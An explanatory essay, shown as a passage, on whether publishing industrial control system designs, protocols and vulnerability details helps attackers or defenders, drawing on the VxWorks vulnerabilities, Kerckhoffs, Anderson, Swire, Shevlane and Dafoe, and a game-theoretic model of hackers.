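# Does Publishing the Design of Control Systems and Software Help Attackers or Defenders?

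## What is a control system's design, and what does it mean to publish it?

An industrial control system is the set of computers, networks and software that runs a physical process such as a water works, a refinery or a power station. Early control systems were isolated from other networks and ran proprietary software on specialized hardware, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US standards agency NIST. Operational technology is the industry's broader term for computers that act on the physical world. Plants have since moved to standard computers and networks, which cost less and let staff reach the equipment remotely, but also make it reachable by other people.

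Engineers, companies and governments have long disputed whether it is safer to publish how a control system works or to keep it secret. Makers of ordinary software have the same argument about source code, and AI models that can search code for weaknesses have changed that argument. Much depends on which part of a design someone publishes and how fast the system's operators can act on what they learn.

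### A pumping station

At a pumping station on a town's sewer network, wastewater runs downhill into an underground tank, the wet well, and two pumps lift it into a pipe that leads to the treatment works. If the pumps stop for long enough, the well overflows.

A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer wired to sensors and to pumps, valves and breakers. The PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, runs a short program called the control logic, and sets its outputs. Under the logic here, the PLC switches on a pump when the water rises above a start level, say two metres, and switches it off when the water falls below a stop level, say half a metre. Engineers call these levels set points. If one pump cannot keep up, the PLC starts the other. It also alternates which pump goes first so that both wear evenly, and raises an alarm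 if the level goes too high or too low. *PLCs give wastewater pumping stations a lift* (2011), an account of a real station by the equipment seller AutomationDirect, describes this kind of logic.

Staff watch the level and the pumps on an operator screen, where they can also change set points such as the start level. Engineers use a separate machine, the engineering workstation, to write the control logic and load it into the PLC. The workstation is an ordinary computer running the PLC maker's software, and anyone who gets hold of it or can imitate it can also replace the control logic altogether.

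The screen, the workstation and the PLC exchange messages in an agreed format called a protocol. The station in the AutomationDirect account uses Modbus, a common industrial protocol whose specification is public. A message might mean "set the start level to two metres".

A utility runs many such sites. For example, the drinking-water control system in Guelph, Canada, links 35 facilities over a private fibre-optic network and serves about 49,000 connections, as Nasby (2020) described in a newsletter for fellow engineers.

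### What there is to publish

People who argue about publishing "the design" of such a system may have any of these in mind:

- Protocol specifications and manuals. They explain the message format and how to install, program and reset the equipment. Some protocols are public, like Modbus. Many makers use formats of their own, or add private extensions to Modbus.
- Source code and firmware. Source code is the text that programmers write. Customers usually receive only compiled code, the machine instructions made from it, and firmware is the compiled code built into a device. A company that sells a PLC has therefore already handed over its firmware, though in a form that is hard to read.
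- Details of a vulnerability, meaning a weakness in a system that an attacker can use. The usual vehicle is an advisory, a notice that names the product, the affected versions, the possible harm and the remedy. A researcher's own paper may go much further and explain exactly where the fault lies.
- A working exploit, meaning a program or method that uses a vulnerability. It spares the reader the skill and labour of turning a description into something that functions.
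- Site information: network diagrams, addresses, set points, which PLC runs which pump. The PLC's maker does not have this. The utility and its contractors do, and some of it reaches the public in the ordinary course of work, as Nasby's article did.

AI model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with a copy run the model, are a later and disputed addition to this list.

A protocol specification covers every station that uses the protocol, while a network diagram covers only one. Thousands of engineers need the specification to do their jobs, but probably few people outside the station need its diagram.

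Keeping a design secret also has limits, because people can work it out from the finished product without its documents. This is called reverse engineering. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) examined 45 industrial product families from ten large manufacturers. The researchers recorded the traffic between devices to recover the layout and meaning of the messages. Where the recordings left gaps, they studied the compiled code that reads and writes those messages. None of the firmware was encrypted or deliberately scrambled. To show how little this can take, they imagine a teenager who plays hacking competitions and has a few weeks, free tools and encyclopaedia-level knowledge of Modbus. They judge her more than capable of working out most private extensions to it.

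That is the opinion of practitioners, and some of their own data count against it. The products ran on many different processors and operating systems, which, they note, makes reverse engineering more expensive and harder to repeat across products. Keeping a design secret seems to make extra work for outsiders, though sometimes only a little, and publishing the design removes that work.

### The life of one vulnerability

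The security company Armis (2019) announced eleven vulnerabilities in VxWorks, an operating system that device makers build into controllers, medical equipment and firewalls. VxWorks was the most common operating system in the products that Wetzels and colleagues examined, at 22 per cent. All eleven vulnerabilities were in the part of VxWorks that handles network traffic. Wind River, which makes VxWorks, acquired that part from the company Interpeak in 2006, and told Armis that three of the vulnerabilities were already in it at the time.

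A programmer wrote the faulty code behind one of those three in 2006 or earlier. Wind River shipped it inside VxWorks, device makers shipped VxWorks inside their products, and plants installed the products. For about thirteen years nobody reported the fault. Armis attributed this to VxWorks being relatively obscure among researchers, so few people had looked. The explanation is reasonable, but it comes from the company that found the fault, and a single case cannot test it. It is impossible to know whether someone else had found the fault earlier and kept quiet. Strictly, a zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix exists. Armis applied the word more loosely to all eleven, meaning that they had no fix when the company found them.

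Armis worked with Wind River on the problem before the details became public, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. On 19 July 2019 Wind River released a version of VxWorks 7 with patches, or corrected code, for all eleven vulnerabilities. On 30 July the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a public advisory. An updated version, CISA's *Wind River VxWorks* (2019), warned that old releases Wind River no longer supported were also vulnerable.

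The fix now existed, but the devices in the plants were as vulnerable as before. Each device maker still had to add the corrected code to its own firmware, test it and issue an update, and each plant then had to install that update. CISA later collected links to manufacturers' notices, including one from the water equipment maker Xylem. In December 2020, nearly seventeen months after Wind River's release, Armis' *Unpatched, Unprepared, Unprotected* (2020) reported that 97 per cent of affected industrial devices were still unpatched. Armis sells products for finding such devices, and Wind River had already disputed Armis' account of how many were at risk, as TechTarget's *URGENT/11 VxWorks vulnerabilities affect millions of devices* reported. The true figure could be much lower, but installing the updates would still be by far the slowest step.

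Plant operators sometimes never learn that a published vulnerability affects their equipment. ProConOS is a software package that many PLC makers license to run control logic on their devices. Wetzels and colleagues found that a ProConOS vulnerability with a 2014 catalogue number was listed only under the software's owner, Phoenix Contact, although other manufacturers' controllers contained the same software. The same vulnerability received a second number in 2016, as if it affected only one Yokogawa controller. Makers seldom publish a list of a PLC's components, so a utility that read the 2014 notice could not easily tell that its own pumps were affected.

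### Why plants patch slowly

An office computer can restart overnight to install updates, but a pumping station has to keep pumping. According to NIST, the manufacturer and the plant both need to test an update thoroughly before it is installed, the plant must schedule the outage days or weeks ahead, and the system may need to be validated again afterwards. Often only one company can service the equipment, and a plant that installs another company's security product without approval may lose support.

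Age makes this worse. NIST estimates that industrial equipment lasts 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for ordinary office equipment. Plants keep using controllers and Windows XP engineering workstations after their makers stop supporting them, and *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of the field, observes that known vulnerabilities in them then stay open permanently. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued after a run of attacks on water utilities' PLCs, explains that the manufacturer of an "end-of-life" device no longer sells it or writes security patches for it, so the owner's only remedy is to replace it.

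Not all of this delay is neglect. The industrial security company Dragos, in its ninth annual *OT Cybersecurity Year in Review*, judged that only 3 per cent of the vulnerabilities it assessed in 2025 called for immediate action, that 71 per cent could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protective measure, and that 27 per cent were not worth fixing at all. But about a quarter of the year's advisories offered neither a patch nor any other mitigation, so even owners who wanted to act at once had no remedy from the manufacturer. An exploit may also appear before the next maintenance period. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* gives a median of 24 days in 2025 between the disclosure of a vulnerability and a public exploit for it, presumably counting only vulnerabilities for which an exploit did appear.

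### Insecure by design

The VxWorks fault was a programming mistake, but much industrial equipment has a weakness that is not a mistake. It carries out commands without checking who sends them, and engineers call such equipment insecure by design. If the pumping station's PLC uses plain Modbus, a message that changes the start level works the same way whether it comes from the operator's screen or from an intruder on the network, because nothing in the message proves its origin. That was a tolerable choice when the network was one cable inside a locked building.

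Wetzels and colleagues found at least one trivial weakness in every product family they examined, and 53 in all. None of the devices required a digital signature on new control logic, which would have shown that it came from the owner's engineers, and 78 per cent required none on new firmware. In some products the workstation's software asked for a password, but the PLC never checked it. Two of the three researchers worked for Forescout, a company that sells security monitoring, and the products came from its customers' plants, so the sample is not random. But their result fits with *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2022), which attributes about 30 per cent of the PLC vulnerabilities disclosed over ten years at nine leading manufacturers to faulty control over who may do what.

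CISA wrote in February 2026 guidance, quoted by the trade outlet MeriTalk, that secure versions of the protocols "have been available for over two decades" but that various barriers had kept them from spreading. These include cost and fear of interrupting the process, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. It is cheaper to keep the old protocol and put a gateway in front of it that checks identities, but this protects traffic only as far as the gateway reaches.

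Insecure design complicates the idea of publishing a vulnerability. There may be no patch to wait for, since the device is working as its makers intended. The manual also already contains most of what an attacker would need to know. In July, CISA (2026) advised water utilities to protect their PLCs by taking them off the internet, setting passwords and restricting which computers could connect, but did not list installing a patch. Manufacturers and researchers also disagree about whether such a weakness counts as a vulnerability. Emerson did not accept several of the findings by Wetzels and colleagues as vulnerabilities and issued no advisories for them. Of the products Wetzels and colleagues tested, 74 per cent carried a security certificate.

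### A map for attackers, or a way to find faults

The case for secrecy starts with the work an attacker has to do. Somebody who wants to interfere with the pumping station has to learn the protocol, find a weakness, make it work on that model of PLC and understand the site, and publishing any of this information saves them effort. Defenders gain less from publication than they would elsewhere, because the plant may not install a fix for years, if there is one. Some manufacturers therefore hold back news of a vulnerability until a patch is ready, arguing that announcing it earlier only raises the risk.

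Wetzels and colleagues reply that the vulnerability is in the product whether or not anyone announces it. Secrecy also hurts defenders. Manufacturers commonly tell plants to protect weak devices by guarding the network around them, but plants can do that well only if they know which devices are weak and how. Certification auditors can test an open protocol against its specification, but they must reverse engineer a private one first, and Wetzels and colleagues think the cost makes them likely to leave it out. Publication can also prompt official warnings. In several cases, neither the manufacturer nor CISA issued an advisory until the researchers had gone public. NIST tells plants not to rely on "security by obscurity", which means counting on an attacker's ignorance of how the system works. Cryptographers have held a stricter version of that rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, since the nineteenth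 century.

The researchers' reply does not fully answer the manufacturers' argument. Silence leaves the fault in place, but an announcement lets more people know about it, and some of them will be attackers. The outcome for the pumping station depends on whether the utility also hears about the fault and can act on it, even if only by disconnecting the PLC from the internet.

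## Does openness help both sides equally?

NIST's advice against relying on obscurity goes back to the French army's need for a cipher that commanders could keep using indefinitely. In January 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for such a cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The best known is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that no harm follows if the enemy gets hold of it.

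Kerckhoffs was talking about the physical parts of a cipher (the tables, code dictionaries and machines), not the key, which is the short piece of information that sender and receiver agree on beforehand. The French army used a code dictionary at the time, and the more officers carried a copy, the more likely the enemy was to capture one. The army could therefore trust it only to its commanders-in-chief, which in Kerckhoffs's view wasted most of the cipher's value.

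### Changing a key and changing a design

Kerckhoffs also required that correspondents be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people who quote the rule about secrecy often forget this one. The two rules belong together because an army that loses a key can choose another, but one that loses its code dictionary has to compile a new one and deliver it to everybody.

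*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, adds that people can use different keys in different places, so that losing one does limited damage. They can also calculate how much work it would take to guess a randomly chosen key, a calculation nobody can make for a secret design. Kerckhoffs was more cautious about keys. He thought it essential to be able to change them, but warned that commanders would be wrong to count on doing so during a long campaign.

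Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT applied the rule to computers in a 1975 tutorial, part of which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a computer security course. Under their principle of open design, protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and never on attackers' ignorance of the design. Many reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and sceptical customers can check it themselves. They also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret.

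In a footnote, they note that people used to military security generally agreed that a system should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but some would have kept the design secret anyway, because an intruder would then have to spend more and run a greater risk of detection. CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from a security research centre at Purdue University, takes much the same position. Its author helped to popularise the slogan against obscurity but came to think that people misuse it. A system that relies mainly on a secret has little protection once the secret is out, but secrecy still makes attackers work harder, and their probing may give them away.

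Neither rule requires designers to publish. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, reads Kerckhoffs as requiring only that publication would do no harm. Schneier thinks publishing is worthwhile when outsiders are able and willing to evaluate the design, and when other people on the same side can use what they learn. He would publish ciphers but not missile guidance algorithms. Kerckhoffs went somewhat further. He wanted the army to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were free to copy. He argued that the army could make full use of a cipher only if it gave up secret methods, and that officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer blunders with their own.

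The Modbus specification easily passes Schneier's test, and a single station's network diagram probably fails it. Kerckhoffs's rule is less useful for the PLC itself. A PLC that runs plain Modbus has no key, so it is a bad system by that rule whether or not its manual is public. A utility that cannot afford to replace the PLC can't use the rule to judge what the manufacturer should publish.

### Anderson's argument

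Software raises a further problem because it contains undiscovered mistakes, and publishing source code helps anyone looking for them. In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under fairly standard assumptions, this helps attackers and defenders equally. In his argument, open and closed systems differ only in how hard it is to find and fix a vulnerability. A later revision, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, corrected one of the formulas and discussed many more exceptions.

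The argument starts from the study of software reliability. Engineers who build safety-critical software have long known that they must test a large program for at least 100,000 hours if it is to run that long between failures. Testers find the frequent faults first, such as one that appears every ten minutes, and the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the remaining faults cause failures at a rate of about *K*/*t* per hour, where *K* is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with, so doubling the testing time halves the rate.

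Part of this is easy to prove. Suppose the testers fix every fault they find, and find faults more slowly over time. If they are still finding *E* faults an hour after *t* hours, they must already have found at least *E* × *t*. They cannot have found more than the program contained at the start, so *E* is at most that number divided by *t*. Anderson's appendix reaches the same kind of limit with an argument from thermodynamics. He then argues, less strictly, that the rate stays close to the limit over a wide range of testing times.

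Now suppose that the owner keeps the source code secret, so that every vulnerability takes *L* times as long to find for anyone without it (Anderson writes λ). If the testers had the source code and the attackers do not, the attackers' rate drops to *K*/(*Lt*).

But suppose the testers also had to work without the source code. Their *t* hours of testing would then be equivalent to only *t*/*L* hours with it, so they would leave more vulnerabilities behind. An attacker with the source code would find those at a rate of *K* ÷ (*t*/*L*), or *LK*/*t*. The actual attackers, who don't have it, are *L* times slower, so their rate is *K*/*t*, which makes the closed system exactly as secure as the open one.

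With *K* = 1, *t* = 10,000 hours and *L* = 10, the possible cases are:

| Testers | Attackers | Vulnerabilities attackers find per hour | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the source code | Have the source code | 1/10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Lack it | Lack it | 1/10 × 10/10,000 = 1/10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Have it | Lack it | 1/10 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000 | 100,000 hours |
| Lack it | Have it | 10/10,000 = 1/1,000 | 1,000 hours |

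Anderson discusses the first three cases. The fourth, which follows from the same arithmetic, is a closed system whose source code leaked after its makers had tested it. A larger *K* would raise all four rates in the same proportion.

Anderson's main sum for the failure rate omits each fault's own frequency, which the appendix includes. Even in the revised version, the line that should give *K*/(*Lt*) works out to *LK*/*t* as printed. His conclusion still holds, because the appendix's formula gives *K*/*t* directly when both sides lack the source code.

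Anderson cites an estimate that *L* is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. The smaller *L* is, the less these cases differ. If outsiders can reverse engineer a product almost as easily as they could read its source code, keeping the code secret has little effect either way.

A manufacturer would prefer its own staff to test with the source code while attackers work without it. Anderson doubted that this advantage lasts. Dozens of employees may test a large product for months, but tens of thousands of outside users then try it without the source code, and their hours soon outweigh the staff's. Industrial equipment may not have enough users for this to happen. With *L* = 10, outsiders need 10,000 hours to match 1,000 hours of staff testing, so a maker of specialised controllers that tested them thoroughly in-house might keep its advantage for a long time. However, Wetzels and colleagues found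 trivial weaknesses in all 45 product families, which suggests that few makers tested that thoroughly.

### If testing removes vulnerabilities more slowly

The two effects of secrecy cancel only if the rate is inversely proportional to the amount of testing. If the rate instead falls with the square root of *t*, so that halving it takes four times the testing, secrecy with *L* = 10 cuts the attackers' rate to about a third of its level in an open system. If testing made no difference, secrecy would cut the rate to a tenth, because hindering the defenders' testing would do no harm. If testing removed vulnerabilities faster than Anderson assumed, secrecy would do net harm.

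Anderson had little evidence on this. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, had studied databases of reported vulnerabilities and found that the number discovered each year in software of a given age declined very slowly, and possibly not at all. Anderson took this as consistent with his model, which also predicts slow improvement. But a slow decline and no decline lead to different answers about secrecy. Discoveries per year also depend on how many people are looking, so the figures do not show how the discovery rate per hour of searching changes.

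Anderson's equivalence fails in one of his own examples. He imagines a system with a million vulnerabilities, each so rare that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find it. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about a thousand of them and will almost certainly miss the one the attacker uses. Anderson presents this as a reason why attackers have the upper hand in general. But making every search ten times slower would give the defender about 10,000 hours instead of 1,000 before the attacker finds a vulnerability, and the defender would lose only testing that had barely helped.

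Rescorla concluded that if vulnerabilities are this numerous and independent, finding and publishing them may do more harm than good, a conclusion Anderson called disturbing. Patching barely improves security because so many vulnerabilities remain, while unpatched software becomes trivial to attack.

### What upsets the balance

Anderson expected real systems to depart from his theorem's conditions often enough for the choice between open and closed to matter, although some readers took the theorem to mean that openness makes no difference in practice. The theorem assumes that there are enough faults for statistics to apply, that the faults are independent and follow the same distribution, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. He compared it to a theorem in economics, which holds that any well-behaved auction raises the same amount of money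 under ideal conditions. But when European governments auctioned radio spectrum, small differences in the rules led to huge differences in revenue. The auction theorem is useful because it tells economists which conditions to examine.

Delay is the clearest reason that openness doesn't help attackers and defenders equally. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, attackers can read an open system's source code to see whether it is vulnerable, but for a closed system they have to build tests first. Defenders face delays too. According to a study that Anderson cites, IBM fixed faults in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Customers may also have good reason to put off an update that could stop a critical system. When Anderson was writing, most network attacks used vulnerabilities that already had patches, and he thought such delays might be the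 main factor in network security.

Manufacturers may not want to fix faults. In Anderson's experience, makers of security products often kept quiet about faults and shipped patches only when something like television coverage forced them to. His group once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing, and the vendor spent the whole period arguing internally about which department was to blame. In another case, vendors told their customers that published attacks were unimportant, so the customers did nothing. These experiences support disclosure after a fixed period of notice, but they come from one group's dealings with vendors, and they show that publication is sometimes not enough to get faults fixed.

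Testers also find different faults. A program that seems very reliable after one person has tested it extensively may show several faults as soon as someone else tries it, which is an argument for having many testers. Hostile testers tend to be better than evaluators paid by the vendor, and source code helps hostile testers spot recently added parts, where most faults are. Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them, and are unlikely to study a smartcard driver as closely as an enemy government might. Simson Garfinkel, who wrote a book on Unix security with the CERIAS post's author, commented on the post that released source code is safer only if people audit it and get the vulnerabilities fixed.

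Open projects may also start with better code, since programmers take more care when they expect others to read their work. Anderson saw an indirect sign of this in the early 2000s, when Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so on the simple model it should have been proportionally more reliable. He supposed that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. Reported vulnerabilities are a crude measure, though, because a product looks better than it is when users do not report faults.

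Finding one fault can also show people where to look for similar ones. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to the processors that protect cash machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Anderson did not try to add these effects up. He called for data and suggested tracking programs that had split into an open and a closed version.

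### The pumping station's missing half

The pumping station doesn't meet the condition that someone fixes each vulnerability as soon as it is found. Suppose the manufacturer kept the PLC's source code secret, and testers without the code spent 10,000 hours on the firmware before the utility installed it. With the numbers above, an attacker who also lacks the source code needs 10,000 hours on average to find a vulnerability.

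Then the manufacturer publishes the source code, and everyone searches ten times faster. Testers find more vulnerabilities, the manufacturer fixes them, and utilities that install the new version benefit. This station cannot easily stop pumping for an update, so it keeps the old version, which the testers' extra work has not improved. Its attacker now needs only 1,000 hours. In practice the attacker may need much less time, because an advisory or a patch can point to a vulnerability that the station still has.

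If the source code had been public from the start, the testers' 10,000 hours would have removed more vulnerabilities before the utility installed the firmware, and the attacker would again need 10,000 hours. Whether a design becomes public before or after installation therefore matters a good deal for equipment that stays in service for 10 to 15 years.

The utility can still gain from a late publication without patching, a benefit that Anderson's formula does not include. If an advisory prompts the utility to take the PLC off the internet, most attackers can no longer reach the vulnerability, however quickly they find it.

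## Under what conditions does publication favour one side?

Anderson worked out when openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Other researchers have asked what makes it help one side more. Three of their models bear on whether a PLC maker should publish the private protocol its controllers use.

### Hidden pits and copied programs

Armies hide their defences, while many programmers publish theirs. Soldiers learned that "loose lips sink ships", and programmers repeat that there is no security through obscurity. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, thought that both slogans were often wrong and tried to work out when each one holds. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders:

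| | Attackers gain little | Attackers gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders gain a lot** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Defenders gain little** | Public domain | Military |

Publishing a map of a minefield favours the attacker, because the enemy would gain a great deal from it and the army has little to learn from outsiders' comments.

How well secrecy works depends on how many times attackers can try, what they learn from each attempt, how well they share it, and how easily the defender can change the defence between attempts. An early draft of the argument, Swire (2001), *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, illustrates this with a leaf-covered pit in a garden path. The pit may well stop the first trespasser, but it will not stop his friends if they see him fall, or if he survives and tells them.

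In one of Swire's examples, an intruder has an 11 in 12 chance of falling into a pit. Suppose twelve paths lead to the house and eleven of them have pits. A gang that watches each member fall will find the safe path after six or seven attempts on average. If the owner moves the pits at random after every attempt, the gang needs twelve on average, because it learns nothing from earlier falls. Intruders who never talk to one another also need twelve. A hidden camera stays useful longer than a pit, since people can walk past it many times without learning that it is there.

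Attackers can easily probe firewalls, mass-market programs and encryption algorithms again and again, and a trick that works on one copy works on the others, so secrecy does not protect them for long. Publication also helps defenders more in these cases than in an army, which can recognise its own soldiers and order them to change a defence. A software company does not know many of its users, cannot privately reach only the honest ones, and cannot make them install anything.

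Swire accepted the programmers' slogan only in part. It depends on the assumptions that disclosure tells attackers little they don't already know, that it leads somebody to improve the design, and that the improvement reaches everyone else who uses it. Where one of these fails, he thought, secrecy is more useful than advocates of open source admit.

Swire announced the paper on Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security researchers, and Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, called it "academic fluff". Aitel thought that analogies between physical and computer security do not work at all. He singled out a passage about a hacker who has only one copy of a program and is afraid to experiment in case it freezes. He explained that researchers almost always control the program they are studying, so they can run it as often as they like and restore it to any earlier state. When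 they talk about "attacking" a program, they mean analysing a copy, not breaking into somebody's machine.

Swire replied that Aitel had conceded the main point, since the number of attacks was what separated the two kinds of security. He added that some software runs only on other people's machines, where a hacker may not have continuous access. Aitel answered that he and Swire meant different things by "attack".

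Aitel's distinction seems right, and it improves Swire's model more than it damages it. An intruder who has never touched a plant before may already have made a thousand attempts on a copy of its equipment. If Swire's variable counts those attempts too, its value differs between parts of a pumping station. An intruder can buy a PLC of the same model and practise on it, but cannot buy a copy of the town's station, and so has to learn its addresses and wiring from documents or on the live network, where each attempt risks discovery. The navy has a similar problem with troopships, as CITP noted in its reply to Swire, because it cannot encrypt a ship and has to hide the route instead.

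Measuring Swire's variables is a harder problem. He ranks them as high or low and gives no numbers. Adam Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought that the amount attackers learn from each attempt, which Swire calls *L*, was harder to estimate than Swire allowed. A defender who underestimates *L* will keep relying on a secret that attackers have already worked out. Swire agreed that *L* is often hard to estimate.

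By Swire's variables, the PLC maker should probably publish its protocol. Attackers can practise on their own controller and share what they find, and Wetzels and colleagues thought a teenager could decode most private extensions to Modbus within weeks. The maker cannot easily change a protocol that thousands of installed devices depend on. The defenders are scattered utilities and contractors with no central authority. But the assumption that improvements reach everyone is weak here, because a utility that cannot replace its PLC does not get a better design and benefits from publication only if it can put a better defence around the old PLC.

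A maker may decide whether to publish a design for reasons other than security. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) divides the incentive to disclose into two largely independent judgments, one about security and one about competition. If a private protocol keeps customers buying the maker's own engineering software, the maker has a reason to keep the protocol secret even where secrecy does nothing to protect the plants.

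### What attackers would have learned anyway

Swire's first assumption is that attackers already know the published information. In *Is this Paper Dangerous*, Shapiro and Siegel studied when governments should share information that terrorists might use, and found that the answer depends partly on how likely the terrorists are to have it already. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe developed this into a general checklist for research that people could misuse.

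In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security, arguing that malicious people could build their own version and that defenders needed to study the original. This dispute prompted Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, to ask whether either side was justified in comparing AI to computer security.

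Publication gives attackers little if they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another. Even if they would not, they have to notice and understand what is published, and they may need money, equipment or other knowledge to use it. Knowledge that defenders want can also serve attackers, as when a description of an alarm shows how to avoid setting it off.

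Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to find it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". The zone includes people with almost no skill when the publication is a finished exploit, and experts when it is a scientific insight that only a handful of people could have had.

They reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same result. If every researcher reasoned that way, everything would be published, so they ask researchers to consider which rule they would want the whole field to follow.

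The same two factors apply to defenders, along with three more: how many extra people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard that solution is to distribute. For example, a company can fix its own website centrally, but fixing a fault in a physical product may require action from every owner.

Software does well on this checklist. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the fault completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a vulnerability on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe think this makes a reasonable case for publishing vulnerabilities, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

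Publishing flaws in locks helps defenders less than publishing flaws in software, because locks are harder to fix. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system by hand in every affected building. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, though he had followed the custom in computer security of publishing flaws. Publication helps defenders least in nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone protect against nuclear weapons.

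Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the norms of software disclosure do not carry over unchanged to AI research, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary human behaviour rather than a fault in code. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud relied on people recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that no vendor can patch. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every call could mean monitoring everyone's conversations. Large technology companies also employed many AI researchers who might work out defences without outside publication.

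They tentatively concluded that publication would do net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not conclude that researchers should keep such work secret, because their framework leaves out the other benefits of open science. Their argument relies on misuse that exploits social habits, so it applies less directly to an AI model that finds faults in software. The release of model weights needs separate treatment.

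A PLC contains software, but it resembles a lock at the last step of the checklist because fixes reach plants slowly. The effect of publishing its protocol therefore depends on the earlier steps. A government agency can reverse engineer the protocol without a published specification, and a vandal who can't program can't do much with one. Publication helps attackers who can write a program from a specification but can't reconstruct the specification from recorded traffic. If Wetzels and colleagues are right about the teenager, there may not be many of them.

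The maker already has the specification, but utilities, certification auditors and sellers of monitoring equipment do not. A monitoring program has to interpret a message to distinguish a routine command from a dangerous one. Plants can protect the old PLC without a patch by installing a gateway or disconnecting a cable, although each plant has to do the work itself. On balance the checklist probably favours publishing the specification. It would not favour publishing a finished exploit for the same PLC, which would bring in many unskilled attackers and give the utility little more information than a good warning could. The checklist gives no weights for its factors, so another person could fill it in honestly and disagree.

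### Who bothers to look

How quickly somebody finds a fault depends on who is looking, and people choose where to look. In-Uck Park of the University of Bristol and Sunoo Park of New York University model this choice as a game in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), and describe their models as the first game-theoretic analysis of the question. That claim needs some care, because *Gaming Security by Obscurity* had already examined whether a system could gain security by learning its attackers' methods. But their models do include the hackers' choice of target, which Anderson's theorem does not.

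Good hackers in the model report the vulnerabilities they find, and bad hackers exploit or sell them. Bad hackers generally gain more, because they can extort or sell for large sums, while good hackers get some professional reputation, perhaps a reward from the vendor, and the satisfaction of making a system safer. Only closed systems cost anything to examine. Besides publishing the design, a vendor can make its system more open by promising not to sue researchers or by paying them for reports, since both make it cheaper to examine.

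Hackers who choose the same system compete to find a vulnerability first. If *n* of them compete, hacker *i* wins with probability

*p*ᵢ = *w*(*s*ᵢ) / (*w*(*s*₁) + *w*(*s*₂) + … + *w*(*s*ₙ))

where *s*ᵢ is the hacker's skill and *w* turns skill into a weight that rises with it. Two equally skilled hackers each win half the time. If one has three times the other's weight, she wins three times out of four. A hacker with no competitors is certain to win.

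Suppose a good hacker gains 1 from winning, a bad hacker gains 10, both are equally skilled, and examining the closed system reduces either hacker's payoff by 2. The good hacker examines the open system, because even a certain win on the closed one would leave her with 1 − 2 = −1. The bad hacker expects 10 × ½ = 5 if he joins her, since he would win half the time, but 10 − 2 = 8 if he examines the closed system alone, where he is certain to win. So he chooses the closed system and exploits what he finds, while the good hacker reports what she finds in the open one.

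If attacking the closed system cost the bad hacker 6, he would keep only 4 and would stay with the open system. Park and Park's proof for two hackers therefore requires his gain to be at least twice the cost. Secrecy protects the system when the cost of overcoming it is high enough.

In practice hackers do not know who else is looking, and they can examine more than one system. Suppose that each of two hackers has a 20 per cent chance of being bad, the share Park and Park use in their calculations. Both examine the open system because it is free. Only bad hackers examine the closed one, so someone examines it only if at least one of the two is bad, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 per cent.

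| First to find a vulnerability | Open system | Closed system |
|---|---|---|
| A bad hacker | 20% | 36% |
| A good hacker | 80% | 0% |
| Nobody | 0% | 64% |

Secrecy keeps all the good hackers away from the closed system but doesn't deter any of the bad ones. Although nobody examines the closed system nearly two-thirds of the time, a bad hacker is still more likely to break into it than into the open one.

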